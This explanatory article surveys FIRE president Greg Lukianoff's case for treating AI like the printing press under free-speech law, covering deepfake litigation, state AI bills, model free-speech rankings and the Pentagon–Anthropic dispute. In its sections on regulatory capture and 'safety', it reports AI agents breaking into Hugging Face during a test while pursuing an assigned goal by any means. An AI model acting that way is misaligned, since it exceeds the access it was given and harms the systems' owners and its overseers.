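# Greg Lukianoff and FIRE on AI as a tool of free inquiry

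## Why do Lukianoff and FIRE compare AI to the printing press?

Greg Lukianoff is president and chief executive of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American nonprofit that defends free speech in court, before legislatures and in public debate. Since 2024 he and his colleagues have argued that artificial intelligence, like the printing press, telegraph, radio and internet before it, speeds up the growth of knowledge. They conclude that government should have no more say over what an AI model may write than over what a printer may print.

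FIRE came to the subject from its work at universities. Alan Charles Kors, a historian at the University of Pennsylvania, and Harvey Silverglate, a Boston defence lawyer, founded it in 1999. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* traces the group to a 1993 case in which Kors's university charged a student with racist hate speech for shouting "water buffalo" at a group of Black women making noise outside his window. Kors advised the student, and the university dropped the charges once he agreed to apologise for rudeness. The "E" in FIRE stood for "Education" until June 2022, when the group changed it to "Expression" as it took on work beyond the campus.

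### What the law protects

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". Courts apply the same rule to state and local governments, but not to private companies. When a developer trains a model to refuse certain questions, FIRE's *Artificial intelligence, free speech, and the First Amendment* treats the refusal as an editorial decision that people can criticize but that is protected from government interference.

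The First Amendment has few exceptions: incitement to imminent lawless action, true threats, fraud, defamation and speech integral to a crime. Misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims in general, is not an exception. These rules apply whether or not the speaker uses AI. In FIRE's example, a user asks ChatGPT for a story in which Lukianoff burns down the FIRE office, then spreads the story as true. The user is as liable for defamation as if they had written it themselves. Outside the exceptions, FIRE says, a government must show a compelling purpose for restricting expressive uses of AI and restrict as little expression as it can.

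FIRE holds that "People, not technologies, have rights", so it bases its legal case on the rights of developers and readers. The key precedent for readers is *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home, and recognised a right to receive information and ideas. FIRE's legislative counsel John Coleman cited the case to Kentucky legislators in *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech* (2026). TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls listeners' rights the strongest ground for protection. The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein likewise argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024) that limits on AI may raise serious constitutional issues when they affect human speakers or readers.

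How far this reaches is still in dispute. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told a Capitol Hill panel, recorded in September by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), that neither "everything is speech" nor "everything's not speech" is right. A writer in the Columbia Journalism Review remains unconvinced that "synthetic text-extruding machines" should have protection for their output, even though the writer, as a journalist, would gain from it. Lensing (2026) reports in *Silicon Speech* that three First Amendment experts were still debating the question at Vanderbilt in November 2026.

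### The argument Lukianoff took to Congress

Lukianoff made the case on February 6, 2024, before a House subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government. The hearing's main target was the National Science Foundation. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024), the Republican chair, Jim Jordan, accused the foundation of paying universities to build AI tools for censorship. Stacey Plaskett, the senior Democrat, called the hearing the sixth turn of a "merry-go-round". Lukianoff shared Jordan's worry about government censorship but saw a greater danger in regulation that would hold back AI as a source of knowledge.

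Lukianoff's reasoning starts from the view that free speech is a human right and that people also need it to understand the world (Lukianoff, 2024, *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*). He argues that knowledge is hard to attain, whatever our senses tell us. It grows by a "necessarily de-centralized process of testing and retesting", in which people chip away at falsehoods and get a little closer to the truth. Nobody can know in advance which claim will survive, so information has to flow freely, even when it looks wrongheaded or useless.

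The printing press, the telegraph, radio, the telephone and the internet each accelerated the process by making information easier to share. AI has "even greater liberating potential". If so, a small group that decides, in the name of safety, what AI may say also decides which ideas and questions everyone else may explore. Lukianoff compares this to universities that set out to curb hate speech and ended up punishing people for reading about racism. AI programs, he said, similarly refuse to answer questions about prohibited topics.

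The argument depends on the claim that open testing corrects error, which Lukianoff asserts more than he shows. In *Lukianoff's Blind Spot*, a reply to a later essay, the blogger Gibb objects that Lukianoff wants every claim tested except his own founding assumption that adversarial inquiry corrects itself once institutions are built around it. Gibb doubts this assumption because government money props up the universities where most of the testing happens. One can reject that diagnosis and still accept that free speech alone does not guarantee good testing.

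One of Lukianoff's arguments for free speech does not carry over to machines. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Cancel Culture, Deplatforming, Censorship & Free Speech*, he defended even bad opinions because "you cannot know the world as it is without knowing what people really think". That reasoning applies to a bigot's speech, which is evidence about the bigot. But a chatbot's paragraph is poor evidence of what any particular person believes, so its value has to come from what it helps a reader learn.

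### From sharing knowledge to producing it

Nico Perrino, FIRE's executive vice president, wrote the Los Angeles Times article *California and other states are rushing to regulate AI* (December 2024), and FIRE (2025) credits him in its statement on that year's AI bills. The article opens with Justice Antonin Scalia's 2011 remark that the basic principles of free speech "do not vary" with technology. He made the remark in an opinion striking down a limit on the sale of violent video games to minors. Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, calls that opinion a "formidable bulwark" for new media.

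Perrino then goes further than Lukianoff and describes AI as doing some of the inquiry itself, which the printing press never did. More information lets people propose and test more hypotheses, but until now the number of humans available to do the work has limited how many. He argues that this limit is gone because "we can now enlist machines to augment our efforts."

Perrino's best precedent is from the 1990s, when Congress tried to keep "indecent" material away from minors online and the Supreme Court struck down much of the law. He quotes the civil-liberties lawyer Mike Godwin, later general counsel of the foundation behind Wikipedia, who wrote that Wikipedia could not exist without the legal fights of that decade. This is one participant's judgement and can't be tested, but the precedent is closer to AI than the printing press is, because it involves the same Constitution and a comparable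 medium.

Others at FIRE have continued to make the comparison. Coleman's slides for the Kentucky hearing, *AI & the First Amendment* (2026), place AI alongside the printing press, broadcasting and the internet. Outside FIRE, Emily Chamlee-Wright, who heads a classical-liberal institute, makes much the same argument in an essay that the Institute for Humane Studies' *Our Gutenberg Moment* (2025) summarises.

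### What print did, and whether censors failed

Print brought benefits quickly. The Preamble's *The Next Enlightenment* reports that book prices fell by as much as 60% within several decades and that more than 200 European cities had printing workshops by 1500. Cities with presses grew roughly 50% faster than those without, though printers may also have chosen towns that were already thriving.

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) is the classic account of how printing helped knowledge grow. Scholars in distant cities could consult the same text, compare it with what they observed and send corrections for the next edition. Adrian Johns disputed part of this in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). He showed that early printed books were often pirated and unreliable, and that readers learned to trust them only after printers, booksellers and learned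 societies had worked for generations to make them reliable. If Johns is right, the press alone did not produce the knowledge that Lukianoff credits to it, and an AI model alone would not produce such knowledge either.

Lukianoff concedes that print caused "profound disruption" in the short term. FIRE carries an episode of the history podcast *Clear and Present Danger* on how the press helped Martin Luther break the religious unity of Europe, and on whether tolerance or persecution followed. The disruption lasted 131 years if measured from Luther's theses in 1517 to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the usual end date for Europe's wars of religion. Print was only one of several causes, but people living then would have found little comfort in the art and science to come.

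No one could have predicted in the early years of printing whether its benefits would outweigh its harms. The media theorist Jeff Jarvis, an optimist, tells people not to fear the new technology in the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2024). He also points out, in the Forum's transcript of the interview, that a conference on print in 1480 would have been looking at books that still imitated handwriting. This uncertainty is a reason to avoid early bans, and equally a reason not to be confident that AI's long-term contribution will outweigh the disruption.

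Lukianoff predicts that attempts to put the genie back in the bottle "will fail". England's history of press licensing is a fair test of that prediction. In 1557 the Crown gave the Stationers' Company, the London guild of the book trade, a near-monopoly on printing, and the guild helped to police what its members printed. Licensing continued, with gaps, until Parliament let the last licensing act lapse in 1695. Forbidden books circulated throughout, many of them smuggled from abroad, so the censors never fully succeeded, but for more than a century they decided who could own a press.

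This record supports Lukianoff's fear of concentrated control better than his forecast that restrictions will fail. Elsewhere in the testimony he warns of a "government-empowered oligopoly" in AI, and the Stationers were one in printing. The record also eases a tension in his case, since he would have little reason to warn Congress about restrictions that were bound to fail. His two claims make the most sense together if he means that regulation will not stop the technology but may determine who controls it.

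### The objection from FIRE's own partner

The Cosmos Institute, which runs a grant programme with FIRE, makes the sharpest challenge to the analogy. Its *A World Unobserved* divides the life of an idea into generation, dissemination and judgment. Charles Darwin spent five years on the Beagle and about twenty more on experiments and doubts before he published *The Origin of Species* in 1859. The press then spread the book across Europe within months, and Thomas Huxley and Bishop Wilberforce fought over it in public. People generated and judged the idea, while the technology disseminated it. Radio, television and the internet expanded dissemination but still left generation and judgment to people.

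AI affects both how claims are produced and how they are judged. It can write what reads like years of research in seconds, without having observed anything itself, and it increasingly summarises and weighs the evidence for the people who are supposed to judge it. The Cosmos Institute fears a closed loop, in which models learn from text, people absorb what the models write, and their writing trains the next models. Conjecture and refutation may continue within this loop without anyone checking ideas against the world. The essay illustrates this with an experiment in which researchers gave chatbots invented medical terms, such as "Casper-Lew Syndrome", and the chatbots repeated or elaborated on the error in 83% of cases. The experiment tested older models on false premises, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current models err in ordinary use. Better models would not remove the worry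 about judgment, because people have less reason to check a source that is usually right.

FIRE's own material supports the distinction. On Coleman's slide, the press "lowered cost of reproducing words", while AI "creates, organizes, and scales expression". Tom Wheeler (2024), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made the same distinction in AI's favour, arguing that Gutenberg released information and AI analyses it to reach conclusions. Perrino finds AI more promising than print because of this difference, which also makes print a weak guide to AI.

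A legal version of the problem came up in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, when Justice Amy Coney Barrett observed that AI might put distance between a platform's decisions about content and any human decision-maker. Newman (2025), in *The AI Attenuation Problem*, replies that the arrival of print in England raised similar legal issues. This comparison may help a court, but it does not answer the Cosmos Institute's objection, which is about how people come to know things. The institute calls the free speech tradition "essential" and does not ask for censorship. One can accept its whole diagnosis and still deny that officials would judge better than a tired reader using a chatbot.

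Lukianoff has since moved some way towards this view. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI links, 6/21/2026*, he acknowledges that AI could enforce an elite consensus by making "certain questions harder to ask", or could help people find out when they are wrong.

### A disowned study and better evidence

Perrino's main evidence that machines already add to knowledge was a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study, which reported that AI had enabled a laboratory to discover 44% more new materials. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, its author, economics doctoral student Aidan Toner-Rodgers, described an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers and also claimed 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations.

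MIT disowned the paper five months after Perrino's article appeared, declaring in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are thanked in a footnote to the paper, had taken their doubts to the university, and they asked people to stop relying on the findings. Perrino could not have known this, but FIRE's reprint of the article gives the 44% figure with no correction. The article's other support is a prediction that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10, made by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI.

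Perrino could have used sounder examples. In October 2022 DeepMind published AlphaTensor, a system that searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers used in much of computing. In arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices with 47 multiplications, where the best method since 1969 had needed 49. Within days the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer beat another of its records, cutting the multiplications needed for five-by-five matrices from 96 to 95. A year later DeepMind's FunSearch came closer still to what Perrino describes. A language model proposed short programs, and a separate checker ran each one, scored it and discarded the failures. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line. The largest such set mathematicians had found before had 496 points.

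These results are new knowledge by Lukianoff's standard, since each passed a test it could have failed. They also avoid the closed loop, because anyone can run the check without trusting the model. Much of science can't be checked this easily. Researchers have to make a new material before they can measure it, and they have to test a new drug in patients. Perrino expected machines to help both propose and test ideas, but where the test needs a laboratory, the case is stronger for proposing than for testing.

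## Why do they oppose laws on what AI may say?

Perrino accepts that more false claims will circulate if AI helps people put forward claims faster than anyone can test them. In his Los Angeles Times article, he grants that the printing press brought a surge of "misinformation" but says it also made the Enlightenment possible. He opposes laws against AI falsehoods because he trusts no government to pick them out. He cites Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in 1945 that "every person must be his own watchman for truth". Perrino argues that the laws on defamation, fraud and forgery are enough where a lie does real damage.

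### California's law on election deepfakes

Perrino's example is a California law from September 2024. That July, Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody, according to his lawyers in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). Elon Musk reposted it without the label, and his post drew more than 100 million views, according to the first ruling in the case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom replied that manipulating a voice this way "should be illegal", and in September he signed two bills.

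One of these laws, AB 2839, covered altered video or audio that a reasonable person would think was real and that was likely to hurt a candidate or undermine confidence in an election. It applied for 120 days before the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). Anyone who received such material could sue. Satirists had to add a label, which Kohls's lawyers say was too large to fit on his videos.

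Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law within about two weeks and struck it down in August 2025. His reasons, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), only partly support Perrino. He objected that the law punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one. He also found the law too vague, partly because, as the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute recounts, California could not say whether Kohls's video broke it. Because that video had prompted the law, the state's failure to classify it is the best evidence in the case for Perrino's distrust of officials deciding what is true.

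But Mendez also found that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. The state lost because it had turned to a ban before trying anything milder. He suggested limiting the law to checkable falsehoods, such as a wrong date for voting, or letting only harmed candidates sue. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as writing that the problem "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat". Still, his proposals for a narrower law suggest he thought government could sometimes tell true from false.

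The other bill, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deepfakes that users reported. Mendez struck it down as well, but under Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He did not rule on the First Amendment question, according to *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026). In January 2026 California asked the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit to reinstate AB 2655, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Pollard's (2025) docket summary, *Kohls v. Bonta*, still listed the case as ongoing in June 2026. The appeal leaves the ruling on AB 2839 in place.

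FIRE and TechFreedom filed an amicus brief, a legal argument from a non-party, in the appeal. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) warns against a political "Ministry of Truth". It gives the example of a deepfake of a candidate reading out words the candidate really wrote. AB 2655 would have required platforms to take down that accurate message because the candidate never spoke the words.

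The brief also argues that no evidence shows deepfakes had a meaningful effect on American elections. This argument is weaker, because the studies and news reports it cites date from 2023 and 2024. In the best of them, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes. They found that half involved no intent to deceive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Those findings are a good answer to the fears about deepfakes in 2024, but the tools have improved a great deal since.

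In *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*, an April 2026 essay from the R Street Institute, Lukianoff and Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the institute, accept that AI can "scale up old abuses and make them cheaper". They propose prosecuting fraud as fraud and extortion as extortion.

That answer works badly for elections. A defamation suit can take years and needs a defendant the victim can find, while an election ends on a fixed day. California's expert told the court that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert replied that crowd-written corrections, such as the Community Notes on Musk's platform X, already work at scale. In January 2024, robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to stay away from the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant responsible $6 million under rules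 on faked caller identity, but a jury acquitted him of voter suppression. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, the lawyer Matthew Shapanka describes the rules that campaigns must now work with as outdated and "written for other problems".

All this makes a fair case for a law against lies about when and how to vote, especially in the last days of a campaign, but not for letting any viewer sue over a parody four months earlier. FIRE's stated position leaves some room for the narrower law. In *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), the group asks legislators to start with existing law and, where real gaps remain, to keep any new rule "narrow, precise, and focused on actionable conduct".

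### What "safety" and "alignment" can cover

Deepfake laws apply to what people publish. Lukianoff worries more about rules that take effect earlier, when a developer decides how a model will answer. He told Congress that a "regulatory panic" could give a small group control over how models answer in the name of "safety" and "alignment". Alignment normally means making an AI system act as its developers or users intend, but it can also mean making the system avoid ideas that officials dislike. A rule that looks like a technical precaution will attract less attention than a book ban.

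The danger is real in China, where rules require AI systems to conform to "socialist core values" and national security priorities, as Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) describe in a comparison of AI speech laws.

But most alignment problems don't involve forbidden ideas. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI repository Hugging Face during a test. Mike Masnick argues in a post collected under Techdirt's *9th circuit* that the agents had not gone rogue, since they were pursuing an assigned goal by any means that worked. Stopping agents from doing this is alignment in the ordinary sense, and a rule requiring it would not limit the questions anyone could ask.

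Even without such laws, a few people who work for AI developers decide how models answer. Lukianoff complains about this too. He told Congress that the biases of the "expert class" often end up in existing AI. His remedy is competition between models, which would at least let readers compare one model's answer with another's.

Lukianoff's warning applies most strongly to rules that depend on what an AI's answer says. A duty to stop a model from attacking other computers gives officials little say over ideas, but a duty to prevent "harmful" answers gives that power to whoever defines harm, which is what he fears.

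### Regulatory capture and dangerous capabilities

Lukianoff's economic objection is that heavy regulation would lead to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the established companies they were meant to restrain. Large companies can easily afford audits, paperwork and lawyers, and can also help write the rules, but the expense can put a start-up out of business. Once the smaller developers are gone, government has fewer companies to pressure and readers have fewer models to compare. Lukianoff told Congress that overreach would give officials the means to censor and to "dominate and distort" how people produce knowledge.

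This is a good argument against requiring a licence to build AI, but a weaker one against a rule that binds only the largest developers. Having no rules would not guarantee competition either, because training a leading model already costs too much for most newcomers.

Lukianoff also claims that decentralised development gives people a better chance against "even Skynet or Big Brother". Skynet is the AI in the *Terminator* films that tries to exterminate humanity. He doesn't explain how decentralisation would stop it. Presumably, many independent developers with their own systems could notice and resist an AI that went wrong.

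The reasoning is sound for opinions, because a reader who gets a slanted account of a war from one model can ask another. It applies poorly to dangerous abilities. If one model helps to shut down a hospital's network, the existence of safer competitors does not restore it. Having more developers also makes it more likely that one of them will be careless.

According to Techdirt, Anthropic admitted soon after the Hugging Face break-in that its own models had done something similar. Incidents like these show why a government might want developers to test models for the ability to carry out such break-ins before release, and to protect the strongest models from theft. Such rules would govern what AI does without restricting its opinions.

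FIRE would point out that hacking is already a crime. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that under the federal hacking law a person, never an AI agent, does the "accessing", which fits FIRE's principle that people are responsible for their tools. But as Masnick notes in his Techdirt post, it is hard to work out which person did the accessing. Punishment also helps little if the culprit is abroad or the damage is permanent.

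Neither Lukianoff's testimony nor his essay with Thierer discusses the risk of an AI system attacking a network by itself. Both came out before the break-in at Hugging Face. The essay lists fraud, impersonation, extortion, defamation, stalking and "criminal misuse" in general, all of which are things people do with AI. It also describes AI systems as "made of speech", so that any control of their output raises free speech concerns. This makes the problem harder, because the commands that break into a network are also text. FIRE's focus on "actionable conduct" is a better standard, and it would allow much more safety regulation than Lukianoff's remarks on the subject suggest.

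### State laws and the comparison with China

Lukianoff and Thierer's R Street Institute essay presents free speech in AI as a matter of national strength. They write that China wants powerful AI but cannot tolerate the questions it invites, and that a model that learns to avoid forbidden subjects becomes less trustworthy on everything else. They fear that American states will bring about a milder version of this problem, with "more hedged, more lawyered, and more sanitized" models. FIRE's 2026 statement argues that fear of liability gives developers a reason to suppress lawful answers. A company that is liable for bad answers will train its models to be cautious if it gains little from frankness.

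They name Colorado's SB 24-205 and say Texas has "its own version". The Colorado law, passed in 2024, requires "reasonable care" to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk systems, as well as impact assessments and disclosures. Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, arguing that the law pressures developers to adopt the state's moral views.

Neither law fits their description very well. Colorado's law mainly targeted systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. As enacted, it exempted ordinary question-answering chatbots only if they had a use policy prohibiting "discriminatory or harmful" content. That condition is close to what Lukianoff and Thierer fear, and a better example than the duty of care they cite. The Texas law forbids developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and under it unequal effects on different groups do not by themselves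 prove intent, so it gives developers much less reason to steer their models towards a state's idea of fairness.

They count more than 1,200 state and federal AI bills in 2025, but by their own figures only 145 became law, and they concede that many of the bills are narrow. They call the result a "patchwork", and Thierer has supported federal preemption, a national law overriding the states' rules, according to the R Street Institute's *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action*. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) that the variety is an advantage, because states can test and compare approaches before Congress settles on one. Anyone who thinks knowledge grows through decentralised trial and error should find that argument hard to dismiss. The idea of blocking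 state laws also divides conservatives, and Schneier and Sanders report that seventeen Republican governors opposed it.

Lukianoff and Thierer cite Stanford University's AI Index to show what America could lose. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion, and they give the First Amendment "some credit" for this lead. The gap is weak evidence for that claim, because the figures leave out China's large state funding and also reflect America's deep capital markets, established technology companies and limits on selling advanced chips to China. The essay itself credits stable government, intellectual property policy and light economic regulation for earlier American successes.

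For 2024, the same index put American private investment in AI at about 12 times China's and 24 times Britain's. Britain protects speech less than the United States does, but it has nothing like Chinese censorship. If freedom of speech drove investment, Britain should have attracted far more than China, but it attracted about half as much.

Section 230, which the essay calls the "primary legal building block" of the AI boom, is also a doubtful explanation. It protects companies that host other people's words, and a chatbot's answers are arguably the company's own. Censorship has not kept China far behind, either. *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, as saying China was only "nanoseconds behind America". Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips, but he would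 not say this about a country that censorship had badly held back.

### A ranking of countries and models

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, provides better evidence on whether law makes models more restrictive. It is friendly to FIRE's view, and its director, Jacob Mchangama, is a senior fellow at FIRE. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ranked six jurisdictions by how well their laws and policies protect speech involving AI. The United States scored 93.8%, the European Union 91.3%, Brazil 85.8%, South Korea 70.0%, India 58.5% and China 12.0%.

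They also scored eight models and the companies behind them. For each, the team answered 27 questions on topics such as stated commitment to free speech, usage policies, openness about training and support for many languages, and then invited the companies to comment. It also sent each model 64 lawful but controversial prompts on subjects such as reproductive rights, colonialism and diversity policy. The prompts counted for 16 of the 66 possible points.

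| Model | Country | Prompts (of 16) | Total (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | United States | 16.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | United States | 12.8 | 39.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | United States | 11.7 | 38.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | United States | 14.6 | 38.6 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | United States | 15.2 | 38.2 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | France | 15.2 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | China | 12.8 | 20.8 |
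| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | China | 8.5 | 14.5 |

The American models lead in total score and the Chinese ones trail, as Lukianoff and Thierer would expect. The pattern is less clear in the prompt scores, where DeepSeek matched GPT-5 and beat Claude, and the French model beat three of the five American ones. The best and worst American models are 4.3 points apart, as are the two Chinese models. DeepSeek might have done worse on the subjects Chinese censors care about most, but companies under the same law clearly made different choices.

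The study can't separate the effect of law from the effect of those choices, because it covers only eight models from three countries, and companies in different countries differ in more than the laws they face. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues conclude that company design plays a "decisive role", reasoning that the models' training data probably differ little. In a separate article about the findings, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt give more credit to the First Amendment and America's "light regulatory touch".

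Outright refusals had become rare by 2025, and the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models engaged more readily with controversial topics than the models the think tank had tested in February 2024. State legislatures were considering hundreds of AI bills during this period, so the result is evidence against the claim that state laws are already making models more timid. The evidence is weak, though, because Colorado had postponed its law until June 2026, and liability may have its effect later.

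Others have read more into the study than it measured. Mattox and Krosse, in *When it Comes to AI, the Market for Truth Outperforms the Ministry*, report that models from more open societies were generally better at "truth-seeking". But the study's researchers scored openness to debate rather than accuracy, and a model can answer all 64 prompts and be wrong in most of its answers. Mattox and Krosse quote Lukianoff, but they work for the Stand Together network, a philanthropic group, not for FIRE.

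A later study suggests that a country's own laws may not be enough to protect its models. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested leading models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that the models were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. American-built models did this too, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. One possible reason is that models learn from text that has already been censored. If so, the First Amendment can stop American officials from censoring a chatbot, but the chatbot's training text will still lack what people in other countries were afraid to write.

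## What happens when officials demand that a model behave differently?

Lukianoff had warned Congress about officials who would force limits on AI models. The main test of his view came in early 2026, when the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic remove limits on its model Claude so that the department could use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

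### The ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms ruled out the two uses throughout, and the Pentagon did not treat those terms as a security risk before the dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company dropped most of them but kept these two because it thought that Claude was too unreliable to run lethal weapons alone and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

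On February 24 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

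Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that "we are very close here".

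The disputed limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through software or see what the department typed into Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. These facts undercut the Pentagon's talk of sabotage, but they also weaken one of FIRE's arguments.

### The separation of power and truth

Lukianoff responded on March 3 with an essay arguing for a "separation of power and truth". The phrase resembles "separation of church and state" and means that people with the power to punish should not also decide what is true. FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) quotes him describing Claude as a system that "talks, explains, summarizes, argues, and refuses" and that "sits in the middle of human inquiry". If that is right, an official who can dictate what Claude refuses can influence the inquiries of everyone who uses it. Lukianoff also signed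 the Foundation for American Innovation's letter *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic*, along with the former CIA director Michael Hayden and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig.

The principle doesn't fit the Pentagon's demand very well, because nothing the department asked for would have changed what Claude tells the public. The department wanted Claude's help with weapons and surveillance, and it used Claude Gov, a separate version for national security customers.

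The principle applies better to the punishment. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers wrote to ask what the measures meant. In a supporting brief, 38 people who work at major AI companies said the measures would chill professional debate about the technology's risks. A competitor that sees this happen has a reason to keep quiet, and perhaps to make its public model more guarded about the government.

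### FIRE's brief

FIRE filed its brief in June 2026 with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute, the tech-industry coalition Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. They argue that the First Amendment protects Claude's design and that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for speaking. Either argument would be enough to win.

The brief's design argument treats Anthropic's choices in training Claude as the company's own expression, because they shape what Claude will say and refuse. Anthropic's staff choose the training data, write a "constitution" (a statement of values), and train Claude to evaluate and revise its answers against it. The brief argues that a government that makes Anthropic undo these choices compels it to speak, much as if it had told a newspaper what to print. The Cato Institute's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in March, had already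 argued that the First Amendment protects Claude's safeguards.

FIRE relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* as precedent, the 2024 Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms moderate posts. The Court's majority said that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve "its own conception of speech nirvana". FIRE reasons that a company that shapes what its model writes deserves at least as much protection, so the government can "no more force AI models to operate absent technical safeguards" than it can force newspapers to print or censor articles. FIRE responds in its brief to the objection that a machine picks the words by arguing that Claude works only because Anthropic gives it "human editorial directions".

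*Moody* does not go quite that far. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling on either law, and left open how the First Amendment applies to algorithms that respond only to what users do. Claude is somewhere between those algorithms and a human editor, because Anthropic writes Claude's values but does not write its individual answers.

The design argument also rests on a mistaken account of what the Pentagon wanted. Hegseth demanded a new contract term, which Anthropic could have signed without retraining Claude. The brief says the Pentagon demanded that Claude embrace "patriotic" values, but Hegseth had written only that the department would move to a "more patriotic service", meaning another supplier. In the brief's main example, Claude picks targets, chooses weapons and launches missiles with no human involved, and it is hard to see a missile launch as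 Anthropic's speech.

The government later helped FIRE's argument when it said during the lawsuit that it feared Anthropic would secretly alter a model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". The government was objecting to the values a company might train into its model, which is much closer to objecting to a newspaper's editorial line.

The retaliation argument does not depend on whether Claude's output is protected, because Amodei's public statements are, and government may not punish a company for them. The brief's best evidence is what officials wrote. Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideological whims", and Michael, in his memorandum justifying the designation, faulted Anthropic because it "opted to publicly spat" with the department. FIRE's John Coleman told Reason (2026) that the case tests whether officials may use federal contracts to make a private business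 "bend the knee".

### Two courts disagree about the motive

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had quietly refused the contract term, and it could not. Lin pointed to Michael's memorandum, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process and that the designation violated the statute Hegseth had cited. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company.

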